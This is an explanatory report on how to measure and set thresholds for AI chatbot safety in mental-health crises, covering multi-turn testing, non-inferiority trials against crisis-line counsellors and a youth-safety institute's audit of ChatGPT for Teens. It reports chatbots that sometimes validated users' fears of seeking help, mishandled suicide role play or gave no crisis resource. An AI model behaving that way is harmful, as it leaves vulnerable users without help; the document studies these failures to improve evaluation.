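Anthropic's results from late 2025 are a clear, though dated, example of how the unit affects a score. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. A developer who tested only single messages would have seen an improvement of 1.4 percentage points between the two models and missed the 30-point improvement in multi-turn conversations.

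The gap was larger when the models had to continue real conversations that had already become worrying. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. These scores measure recovery from a bad start, so they don't estimate how often a new conversation would go wrong.

The gap between messages and conversations persists in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives separate results for the model on its own, which outside developers reach through an API, and for the Claude.ai app. The app adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

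| Model | Single messages, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the fall from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 60% for Fable 5.1 is not evidence that the newer model is worse. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic has since announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

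The conversion formula cannot explain the difference between Fable 5.1's two API scores. At a failure rate of 0.7% per reply, a conversation would need about 73 independent replies to reach a 40% chance of failure. At least part of the difference arises because the conversation test is stricter. Anthropic grades single replies on whether they are harmless and whole conversations on whether they are appropriate. Failures may also become more likely as a conversation develops. DistressBench's smaller gap between short and longer conversations is similarly ambiguous. A developer therefore can't calculate a failure rate per conversation from single replies and has to test whole conversations.

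The table also shows that a threshold has to apply to a product and not just to a model. With the Claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94%. If another company built an app on the same model without comparable instructions, its users would not get that protection. In August 2026, Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants, covering more than 50,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study the differences between the API versions, which evaluators usually test, and the consumer apps. In the evaluation, newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes handled creative writing and role play about suicide poorly.

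### Harm without an unsafe message

Even a test of whole conversations can miss harm if graders look only for a bad reply. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that a person can deteriorate even if no single message is overtly unsafe. Someone might use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep and withdraw from other people as their attention narrows to it. The harm would come from hundreds of replies, each of which might be kind and reasonable.

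Anthropic's reviewers found a mild form of this problem in Fable 5.1. The model sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help or acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions. Anthropic notes that these remarks always appeared in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards human support. One such reply might pass most safety tests, but a user who received the same validation every night for a month could become less willing to call anyone for help. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai instructions before release, which partly corrected the behaviour.

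Morrin recommends grading the whole dialogue and reporting how it changes from turn to turn. Psychosis-bench, an existing test, does this over 12 turns. An AI grader marks whether each reply challenges, continues or amplifies a user's delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it offers a safety intervention. Testers can plot the results as a curve to see when a conversation began to go wrong. Researchers could also use a method from studies of medical outcomes to measure how many turns usually pass before the first sign of high risk.

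Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, but many tests use only about five turns, which keeps them cheap and easy to grade. Morrin suggests periodically checking short tests against much longer conversations. If a chatbot's ranking changed at 200 turns, testers would know that the five-turn result was a poor guide to longer conversations.

Some studies simulate long conversations but grade one message at a time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 8,640 simulated conversations with four models available in 2025, using scenarios modelled on real cases of suicide, psychosis and other harms. An AI grader judged that 53% of the replies it marked improved the user's situation, 10% made no difference and 37% made it worse. The researchers withheld the conversation history from the grader so that it would judge each reply independently. This makes the marks easier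 to compare but hides any harm that depends on earlier messages.

We cannot convert the 37% rate of bad replies into a rate per conversation without knowing how those replies were distributed. The share of conversations with at least one bad reply could range from a little over a third, if the bad replies were concentrated in conversations that went wrong from start to finish, to nearly all, if they were spread evenly.

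### Can help for some users offset failures for others?

People who agree on a chatbot's failure rate can still disagree about whether it is tolerable. On a population view, a chatbot is acceptable if its users as a group are safer with it than without it. On a per-interaction view, a developer owes every user a minimum standard of safety, however many other people the chatbot helps.

The case for counting the whole population is strongest for people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and costs little or nothing, and some people will tell it what they would not tell a doctor. If a developer blocks crisis conversations and a user then dies alone, that death is just as irreversible but never appears in the chatbot's failure rate. Counting only failures therefore rewards a company for turning people away. Contact may also help. Morrin cites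 research on crisis lines in which people often improved during supported contact, although the helpers were human.

The view can be written as a simple condition. Let a be the risk of death after an adequate response, m the risk after a missed crisis, and c the risk if the person had no chatbot at all. With a failure rate of p, the average risk with the chatbot is a + p(m − a). The chatbot lowers the average risk if

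p < (c − a) ÷ (m − a)

The acceptable failure rate depends almost entirely on c, the risk without a chatbot, which nobody has measured. With the earlier illustrative risks of 3% after an adequate response (a) and 4% after a missed crisis, the service would reduce deaths overall at any failure rate below 50% if c were 3.5%. If c were 3.1%, the limit would be 10%, and at 3.01% it would be 1%. If the person would have received equally good help elsewhere, c would equal a, and no failure rate above zero would leave users better off.

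Supporters of a per-interaction minimum can object that an average may improve while some people become less safe. Suppose the risk without a chatbot is 3.05%, so the break-even failure rate is 5%. A chatbot with an average failure rate of 1% is well below that. But if it fails in 10% of conversations with one-tenth of its users, as in the clustering example, their risk rises to 3.1%, which is higher than it would have been without the chatbot. These may also be the users who were already most vulnerable, which is why developers need separate failure rates for subgroups.

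Consent also matters. A patient who agrees to a risky operation usually hears the odds and expects to benefit personally. Chatbot users seldom know the failure rate, and someone in a crisis is poorly placed to weigh it. A company that profits from the service also has a reason to believe that the benefits outweigh the harm. Testing whether a chatbot gives out dangerous information is far easier than proving that it saves lives, so a minimum standard is harder to dismiss.

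Someone who favors counting across the whole population can reply that if everyone faced the same small risk and was safer overall, each user would have good reason to accept that risk. This argument is strong when failures are random, but it doesn't hold when they repeatedly affect the same people. It also doesn't justify failures that the developer could easily have prevented.

No developer can guarantee that a failure will never happen, so even under the per-interaction view, the minimum has to be a limit on each person's risk. If that limit is too strict, the developer may withdraw the service and leave some users with nothing. A workable minimum would concentrate on the worst failures. For example, the minimum for the invented service might be that even someone with 20 crisis conversations a year has at most a 1% chance of a critical failure that year. If failures were independent, the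 limit per conversation would be about 0.05%, half the placeholder limit of 0.1% in the severity scale.

A developer can use both views if it applies the limit on critical failures first. A product that exceeds the limit should not handle crisis conversations, whatever its average benefit. For a product within the limit, the population comparison can help the developer decide whether offering it is better than offering nothing. If the developer started with the population comparison, it could use a claimed benefit to justify almost any failure rate, as the 50% example shows.

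### What evidence a net-benefit claim would need

A company that claims its chatbot does more good than harm needs more than stories from grateful users. Such stories count rescues without counting the people who received no help, just as lawsuits count deaths without counting successful conversations. The company would need:

- the number of people at risk who used the chatbot, and how many crisis conversations each of them had
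- a comparison group, to estimate what would have happened without it. A company could introduce a new safeguard in some places before others, although that would test the safeguard and not the whole service
- the number and severity of failures in ordinary use, including how they were distributed among users
- what happened afterwards, such as whether people contacted the help they were offered, harmed themselves, went into hospital or died.

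Transcripts alone cannot supply the last item. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things while in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. The proposed remedy is for clinicians to report suspected cases and for users to donate transcripts, which researchers could, with consent, link to health records showing hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Privacy would need strong protection, people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and people who have died can no longer give consent.

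Deaths are also too rare for a small study to detect a difference. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3.5% risk of death from a 3% risk, researchers would need roughly 20,000 people in each group. To distinguish 3.1% from 3%, they would need about 470,000 per group. The invented service has 5,400 users at risk in a year, so recruiting for even the smaller study would take more than seven years.

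Researchers can learn sooner from more common outcomes. Morrin suggests asking people immediately after a conversation how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then following their sleep and behaviour. Studies could also record whether a user accepted a referral and reached someone. If these measures got worse, there would be strong reason to doubt that the chatbot prevents deaths, although an improvement would not prove that it does.

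## Setting the threshold against human helpers: the non-inferiority method

Proving that a chatbot prevents deaths could require studying hundreds of thousands of people. A developer needs far fewer to find out whether the chatbot misses crises more often than the human helper the user might otherwise have reached.

Drug researchers approach questions of this kind with non-inferiority trials, which test a new drug against an existing treatment instead of a placebo because withholding that treatment would be unethical. *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues, 2011) describes the typical case as one where the standard therapy already reduces the risk of death or irreversible harm. The main US reference is guidance from the drug regulator, the FDA, titled *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*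 (2016).

### The hypotheses and the test

Researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the comparator, and then look for evidence against that assumption. Let p_A be the AI's failure rate in crisis conversations, p_H the human helpers' failure rate, and M the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest amount by which the AI may do worse and still count as acceptable. The two hypotheses are:

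- null hypothesis: p_A − p_H ≥ M (the AI is worse by the margin or more)
- alternative hypothesis: p_A − p_H < M (the AI is worse by less than the margin, or is no worse at all).

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the top of the interval is below M, they reject the null hypothesis and call the AI non-inferior. Only the top of the interval counts, so an AI that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. This is stricter than a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which would give the same AI a 5% chance.

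Suppose the invented service runs a trial with a margin of 2 percentage points and 4,730 crisis conversations in each group. The human counsellors fail in 473 conversations, or 10%. If the chatbot fails in 490, its failure rate is 0.4 points higher and the confidence interval reaches 1.6 points, so it passes. If it fails in 520, its failure rate is 1 point higher, but the interval reaches 2.2 points, so it does not pass.

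A treatment can be worse than the old one and still count as non-inferior. The FDA illustrates this with a result whose whole confidence interval lies between zero and the margin. Such a result shows that the new treatment is worse, but by less than the margin, so it passes.

### Where the margin comes from

The margin is the most important choice in the trial, and the FDA sets it in two steps. The first step is to find M1, the comparator's entire effect over a placebo. Researchers estimate it from past trials, usually taking the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to avoid overstating it. If a new drug is worse than the comparator by M1 or more, it may have no effect at all.

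The second quantity, M2, is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. It can never be larger than M1, and it is usually smaller. A drug that lost nine-tenths of a life-saving effect would still be better than a placebo, but few doctors would want to prescribe it.

The FDA used this method to set a mortality margin for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, compared with an older drug, streptokinase. Past placebo-controlled trials suggested that streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points, so M1 was 2.1 points. The FDA then judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should lose no more than half of this 2.1-point benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.

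Streptokinase saved at least 21 lives per 1,000 patients, and the trial had to show that giving reteplase instead would lead to fewer than 10.5 extra deaths per 1,000. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA expressed the margin as a ratio because mortality in the placebo groups had been falling. If a clot-dissolving drug prevents a constant fraction of deaths, it saves fewer lives as deaths become rarer, and a fixed margin of 1.05 points becomes too generous. The comparator, alteplase, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. Keeping half of that benefit meant a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk, and 0.89 ÷ 0.78 is 1.14. The trial therefore had to show that mortality on tenecteplase was less than 1.14 times mortality on alteplase. The upper limit was 1.104, so the drug passed.

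A chatbot's margin needs the same care. A margin of 2 percentage points may seem modest when human helpers fail 10% of the time, but if the human failure rate fell to 1%, the same margin would let the AI fail almost three times as often as the humans. A margin set at one-fifth of the human failure rate would shrink from 2 points to 0.2.

### How much loss is acceptable when the harm is irreversible

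The FDA says M2 should generally be more stringent when a treatment failure leads to an irreversible outcome such as death. But it concedes that large heart trials rarely require a drug to keep more than half of the comparator's effect, even where a stricter rule might be clinically reasonable, because the trials would become too big to run.

European regulators are less accommodating. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency says that if no feasible trial can exclude a clinically relevant difference, researchers should admit this rather than choose an arbitrary margin that they can achieve. It adds that setting the margin as a fraction of the comparator's effect is not in itself a clinical justification. Losing half of a very large effect could still be a very large loss.

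The European position is the better guide for chatbots, as the earlier illustrative risks show. If the risk of death is 3% after an adequate response and 4% after a missed crisis, a human service that fails 10% of the time leaves its users with an average risk of 3.1%. If their risk with no service were 3.5%, the service's effect (M1) would be 0.4 points. A chatbot that had to keep half of that effect could raise the risk of death by up to 0.2 points, which would take 20 extra points of failure. It could therefore miss nearly 30% of crises and still meet the "keep half" rule. If the risk with no service were 3.2%, the same rule would allow only 5 extra points of failure.

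Nobody has measured these risks, so a developer has to defend the margin by its consequences. On the invented service, which has 18,000 crisis conversations a year, a 2-point margin allows the AI to miss up to 360 more crises than human helpers would. On the illustrative figures, that means up to 3.6 extra deaths. A 0.2-point margin allows up to 36 more missed crises and 0.36 extra deaths. Anyone who proposes a margin should publish the number of extra missed crises and deaths it allows, with the assumptions behind those numbers.

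The FDA's guidance on the method covers only effectiveness, while the European Medicines Agency's also covers safety and says the margin should then rest on an acceptable increase in risk. A missed crisis could count as a failure of effectiveness in a crisis service, because recognising crises is the service's purpose. In a general chatbot, which people use for other things, it is more like a side effect, and so a matter of safety.

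### How many conversations a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_H(1 − p_H) + p_A(1 − p_A)] ÷ (M − d)²

Here d is the expected difference, p_A − p_H. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided error of 2.5%, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power. Power is the chance that the AI passes if its true failure rate is what the researchers expected.

If both failure rates are 10% and the margin is 2 points, each group needs 10.51 × 0.18 ÷ 0.02², or about 4,730 conversations. The last column below shows how long the invented service would take to fill both groups from its 1,500 crisis conversations a month.

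| Human failure rate | Expected AI failure rate | Margin | Conversations per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2 points | 4,730 | 6 months |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 1,070 | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 11% | 2 points | 19,700 | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | 18,900 | 2.1 years |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 points | 52,000 | 5.8 years |

Halving the margin quadruples the size of the trial. The trial can be much smaller if the AI is slightly better than the humans, but must be much larger if it is slightly worse. The last row is the most discouraging for high-stakes uses. Showing that an AI is close enough to the human helpers gets harder as the helpers get better, and a model would be obsolete long before a six-year trial ended.

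The trial must be larger still if it includes several conversations with the same person, because the outcomes of those conversations are related. If each user contributes m conversations and the correlation between one user's outcomes is r, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the sample increases from 4,730 to about 8,500.

Poor grading is a particular danger in a non-inferiority trial because it makes the two groups look alike, which is the result the company wants. In an ordinary drug trial, the company has a reason to avoid careless measurement, which tends to hide a real benefit. Suppose the humans fail 10% of the time and the AI 13%, so the AI should not pass with a 2-point margin. If the grader catches only half of the failures in each group, the observed rates will be 5% and 6.5%, a gap of 1.5 points, and with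 a large enough sample the AI will pass.

### Who the comparator should be

A user in crisis might otherwise have spoken to a clinician, a crisis-line counsellor or a friend, used a search engine, or told nobody. The threshold can vary greatly depending on which of these alternatives the chatbot is compared with. Suppose that without the chatbot, 20% of the invented service's users in crisis would call a crisis line that fails 10% of the time, 30% would tell a friend who fails half the time, and 50% would get no help. If getting no help counts as a failure, the overall failure rate would be 67%. A chatbot that failed in 40% of crisis conversations would do much better than that overall, but it would be four times as likely as the crisis line to fail the people who would have called it.

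The chatbot can't tell which users those are, and someone who has already told it about a crisis may feel less need to call anyone. A crisis line is therefore a better comparator than the average alternative when setting a threshold for conversations about suicide. Comparing the chatbot with "nobody" is relevant to a separate decision about whether offering the service is better than offering nothing.

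Drug regulators reason in a similar way. Under ICH E10, an FDA-adopted international guideline on choosing control groups, a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. By analogy, a developer shouldn't take credit for an AI that does better than no help when users could reach a working crisis line.

Clinicians seem the most demanding comparator, but they miss many crises too. Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes in *Chatbot Safety* that among people who die by suicide, roughly half are in treatment for a mental disorder and most deny any intent when asked.

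For medical emergencies, the natural comparator is a nurse on a telephone triage line, or a poison specialist if the question is about a dose. A developer would need separate baselines for these, because recognising a heart attack over the phone takes very different skills from asking about suicide.

### How often human helpers fail

The most detailed evidence on crisis lines is old and unflattering. For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US centres. *Established Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2016) reports that helpers did not ask 723 of 1,431 of these callers, about half, whether they were having suicidal thoughts. In 159 calls, helpers knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means,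 but they asked in only 30 of those calls whether an attempt was already in progress.

Many callers were not suicidal, so failing to ask about suicide did not always mean missing a crisis. A stricter measure of failure gives a lower figure. According to Baxter's summary of a Boston Globe report, 15.5% of the 1,431 calls fell below minimum standards for evaluating risk and providing counselling.

Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007), which quotes from the same newspaper coverage, mentions 33 apparent suicide attempts during calls but only six rescue efforts, in some cases because the caller hung up. Helpers told four callers that they might as well kill themselves. Four in 1,431 is 0.28%. Even if the four came from all 2,611 monitored calls, the rate would be 0.15%, which is above the 0.1% limit for critical failures in the invented service's severity scale.

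A second study, described by Joiner and colleagues, allows a more direct estimate of missed crises. Researchers followed 1,085 callers whom eight centres had classed as suicidal and 1,617 classed as in crisis but not suicidal. About three weeks later, they reached 801 of the second group, and 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. If the same share applied to all 1,617, the centres had missed about 105 of 1,190 suicidal callers, or 9%.

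Only 27 of the 52 said they had told the crisis worker about these thoughts. Counting just those callers lowers the estimate to about 5%. Both estimates depend on callers' memories and the assumption that the study included the two groups in the proportions in which they normally call.

These figures may no longer describe American crisis lines. The findings led the national network to write standards for assessing suicide risk, which it expected all its centres to follow by September 2007. Practice probably still varies. In Germany, 26% of counsellors surveyed for *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* said that they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or asked only if the caller mentioned it first. Their service did not require them to ask. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* found that compliance with guidelines on asking about risk varied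 considerably among the ten centres observed. The share of callers at risk also ranged from 3% to 57%, which makes the centres' raw failure counts hard to compare.

Newer American data are much more positive, but they measure callers' own accounts of whether the call helped. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) report interviews with 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 centres in 2020 or 2021. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

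These results cannot be used as a failure rate because of how callers were selected. The counsellors identified which callers were suicidal, so anyone whose danger they overlooked never entered the study. They also did not approach callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people they approached, 269 refused to be contacted, and the interviewers could not reach another 141 of those selected.

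A human service also fails when nobody answers. In 2025, counsellors answered 91% of calls, texts and chats to 988 nationally, according to KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* (2025). If 9% of contacts go unanswered and counsellors fail in 10% of the rest, the service fails in about 18% of all contacts. This overstates the problem if people who hang up soon call back. The GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that answer rates for calls had risen since 2022, while those for texts and chats had varied.

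The human baseline could therefore be 5%, 9%, 15.5% or 18%, depending on what counts as a failure. With a margin of one-fifth of the baseline, the AI's maximum failure rate would range from 6% to about 22%. A developer free to pick a baseline from the literature could choose one high enough to justify almost any product.

Figures for chatbots have the same weakness. Insel reports Slingshot's study of its own therapy chatbot, Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations as high risk. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the rest. They judged 80 of these to be high risk, and Ash had responded appropriately in 77. Slingshot's false negative rate of 0.38% is the remaining 3 conversations divided by all 800 that the AI judge flagged. Dividing by the 536 that either the classifier or the clinicians identified as high risk gives 0.56%.

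Missed crises were counted differently for Ash and for the crisis line, so the results don't show that Ash is more than ten times as good. The follow-up study found missed crises by asking the callers, and nearly half of those callers had never told the crisis worker about their suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who read transcripts can't identify people who completely conceal their danger. Insel acknowledges that there is no like-for-like comparison and that the AI judge may have missed some cases. A fair comparison would measure the humans and the AI in the same study, with the same definition of failure and with graders who don't know which is which.

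### Whether the comparator works

A non-inferiority trial also relies on the comparator having its usual effect, which the trial doesn't measure. Two treatments can look alike because both work or because neither does. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from ineffective ones. Without a placebo group, researchers have to infer it from earlier trials, run under similar conditions, in which the comparator reliably did better than a placebo.

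This is a serious problem in mental health. Both FDA documents list depression and anxiety among the conditions for which drugs known to be effective often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. The FDA warns that non-inferiority trials for such conditions may be uninformative.

The evidence for crisis lines is weaker than for those drugs, because it comes mostly from studies with no comparison group. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. But people often call at their worst moment, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Gould and colleagues note that 43.2% of suicidal callers in an earlier evaluation had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks.

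The callers' own judgement can't supply M1 either. Taken literally, the 88.1% figure would mean nearly nine in ten of these callers would otherwise have died, far above Litman's estimate for people at high risk. Callers can truthfully report that a call helped them without knowing what would have happened if nobody had answered.

Population-wide suicide data offer some indirect support. Research cited in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* found fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched. Other changes in the same years could have contributed, and the finding does not show how much effect each call had.

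A developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing missed crises instead of deaths. Without a counsellor, nobody recognises the crisis, so a counsellor who responds adequately 90% of the time has a large effect on that measure. A trial could then show that the AI recognises and responds to crises about as well as counsellors do, but not that either saves lives. A company whose AI passes should not claim that it saves lives.

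### Weak comparators and slipping margins

Critics can object that parity with human helpers is too low a bar. In one study, counsellors did not ask half the callers about suicide, so a chatbot could match them and still be dangerous. One reply is to choose a better comparator. The FDA suggests that when similar drugs vary considerably in their effects, researchers may compare the new drug with the most effective one. A chatbot could likewise be compared with the best crisis centres, or with counsellors who follow the national standards.

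This creates a double standard, since regulators might block a chatbot that fails 12% of the time while a crisis centre that fails 15.5% of the time continues to operate. Some asymmetry is reasonable because a counsellor can send an ambulance or stay on the line until someone arrives, whereas Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that passed these conversations to direct human support. An AI that only equals a counsellor at recognising danger will therefore often provide less help. Even a strong comparator does not limit the worst failures, so a developer also needs a fixed limit on those.

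Performance can also decline gradually if a company shows that its first model is non-inferior to counsellors but then tests each new model only against the previous one. Drug researchers call this decline "biocreep". With a 2-point margin and 4,730 conversations per group, a model that is really half a point worse than its predecessor passes about two times in three. Five such steps would raise the failure rate from 10% to 12.5%, which is outside the original margin, even though every model passed its test.

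The remedy is to compare every version with human helpers, not just with the previous version. Human performance also needs to be measured repeatedly, because crisis lines change. The European Medicines Agency warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently than researchers assumed when they set the margin.

### Failures that every copy shares

A chatbot's failures tend to cluster on the same users, so someone it has failed once may get no better help by trying again. Someone who calls a crisis line a second time, however, may reach a different counsellor. A standard non-inferiority test would still treat the two services as equal if their average failure rates matched.

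Shared failures can also appear suddenly. If an update stopped the invented service's chatbot from recognising one kind of indirect hint, which occurs in 5% of crisis conversations, it would miss all 75 of those conversations in the first month. Hundreds of counsellors are unlikely to all start missing the same hint overnight.

A developer that finds such a fault can correct it in every copy of the AI at once, while the American crisis network gave its centres about nine months to adopt the new standards. Human failures are not fully independent either, since a badly run centre can fail many callers in the same way. Shared failures are more manageable for these reasons, but only if the developer finds them. A chatbot trial should therefore report how many people the chatbot failed repeatedly, as well as the average, and a passing result should apply only to the version tested.

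### Randomising people in crisis

The clearest comparison would randomly assign people in crisis to a counsellor or a chatbot. Researchers should not do this if they have strong reason to believe the chatbot is worse. But if they are uncertain, and every participant can still reach a human, a randomised trial may be more ethical than releasing the chatbot to millions of people without one.

An add-on trial would be easier to defend. Everyone would keep full access to a crisis line, and half would also get the chatbot. The FDA recommends this design for drugs when a placebo alone would be unethical. The trial would show whether adding a chatbot helps, but not whether a chatbot can replace a counsellor.

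Recruitment is a less obvious problem. A missed-crisis trial studies people whose danger nobody has recognised, so researchers can't identify them in advance to ask for consent. To include them, the invented service would have to randomise all its users and wait for crises to occur. At a base rate of 0.15%, it would need about 6.3 million conversations to obtain the 9,460 crises for both groups. Human counsellors would have to handle half of those conversations, although almost none would involve a crisis.

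Simulated crises avoid both problems. Actors or AI-generated personas could present the same cases to counsellors and to the chatbot over text, and clinicians could grade the transcripts without knowing who had written the replies. No one would be in danger, and the researchers would know which cases were crises because they had written them. At half an hour each, 4,730 conversations would take about 2,400 hours of counsellors' time, which is expensive but feasible. The main weakness is that role plays may be easier or harder than real conversations, and the difference may not be the same for humans and AI. It would be sensible to start with simulations and proceed to an add-on trial only if the chatbot passes.

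### Why better average symptoms are not enough

Some chatbots have done well in randomised trials, but those results don't prove that they are safe. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that uses generative AI to provide therapy. Heinz and colleagues found a large reduction in depression after eight weeks, with average scores about 0.8 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Therabot user did better than about 79% of that group.

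In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, Kabrel (2025) argues that such results do not show that chatbots are equivalent to therapists. Participants in the Therabot trial knew whether they were using the chatbot, which may have raised their expectations. The researchers recruited through social media, and people who volunteer for chatbot trials are usually motivated and often not in crisis. Most such trials also exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. Kabrel calls for head-to-head trials against human therapists, ideally with a non-inferiority design.

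Even a head-to-head trial could miss rare harm if it measured only symptoms. A chatbot might improve the mood of 199 people and give the 200th dangerous advice, and the average symptom score would hardly change. Ratings of therapy quality have the same limitation, because a model can be warmer and more skilful than a therapist in most sessions and still mishandle the few in which someone's life is at risk.

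A trial of ordinary size would also contain too few crisis conversations. If 20 participants each had one and the chatbot's true failure rate was 10%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no failures. If only one participant in ten had a crisis conversation during the trial, researchers would need to recruit 47,300 people per group to obtain 4,730 such conversations in each.

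## Setting a fixed threshold, and what testers, engineers and laws require

A non-inferiority trial needs thousands of crisis conversations and a reliable figure for how often human helpers fail. A fixed threshold needs neither, because someone sets the acceptable failure rate in advance, but that rate is hard to justify.

### The 95% minimum for clear disclosures

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for parents, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products that children use. The institute requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

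The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute doesn't demand perfection, since humans make mistakes too. But it holds that when a miss can be fatal, the right standard is "vigilance rather than precision", which means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer crises. The institute bases its thresholds on clinical guidance and expert advice, so the 95% figure is an expert judgement rather than a calculated value. It sets thresholds separately for each test plan and may change them as the evidence improves.

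The institute applies its strictest standards to five "Red Lines", kinds of harm that can be extreme and often irreversible:

- facilitating suicide or self-harm
- facilitating sexual exploitation or grooming of minors
- facilitating access to dangerous substances or their use
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality, such as psychotic delusions
- facilitating disordered eating.

It also does not average its scores, because good results elsewhere could then offset a life-or-death failure. Instead, it rates each harm by its severity and likelihood. It rates a product an "unacceptable risk" if a severe harm occurs even infrequently, and a "high risk" if a severe harm is unlikely to occur.

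### What the institute found in ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, instructions and safety classifiers that ChatGPT applies to accounts it classifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before launch and half after. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

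The crisis test used 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each reply offered:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
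| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered no resource for about 52 of the 201 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for its 74% success rate runs from roughly 67% to 80%, so chance can't explain the gap between the result and a 95% standard. The fall from 77% to 74% is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about six prompts and the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

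The 74% covers conditions outside the Red Lines, such as depression. ChatGPT missed the 95% standard on three of the five Red Lines. On suicide and self-harm, it offered a resource 88% of the time, both before and after the launch. On eating disorders, it improved from 78% to 83%. The third was impaired reality, the institute's term for psychosis and mania.

Each of these results is based on only some of the 201 prompts, so it is less certain than the overall figure. On a set of 25 prompts, for example, a system with a true success rate of 95% would score 88% or lower about 13% of the time.

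The institute's test measured how ChatGPT responded, not whether it recognised the danger, although the institute calls these failures of detection. ChatGPT could recognise the danger and urge a teenager to wake a parent, and still fail if it named no hotline, professional or medical resource. Clinical reviewers judged much of the content sound, and ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm. On the invented service's severity scale, most of the misses would count as severe or moderate, not critical.

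Counting referrals also misses a change that may matter more. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. One prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. If a chatbot doesn't ask where the friend is, it has less information about how urgent the danger is, even if it supplies a phone number.

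### Alerts that did not arrive, and OpenAI's reply

ChatGPT can alert a parent when it detects a high-risk situation on a teenager's linked account. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and posed as four teenagers with explicit crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

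Two accounts that testers used for weeks produced two alerts each. On the account that predated the launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. On the later account, both came within an hour of the testers raising the topic. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity. Four alerts are too few to establish that, and OpenAI offers another explanation.

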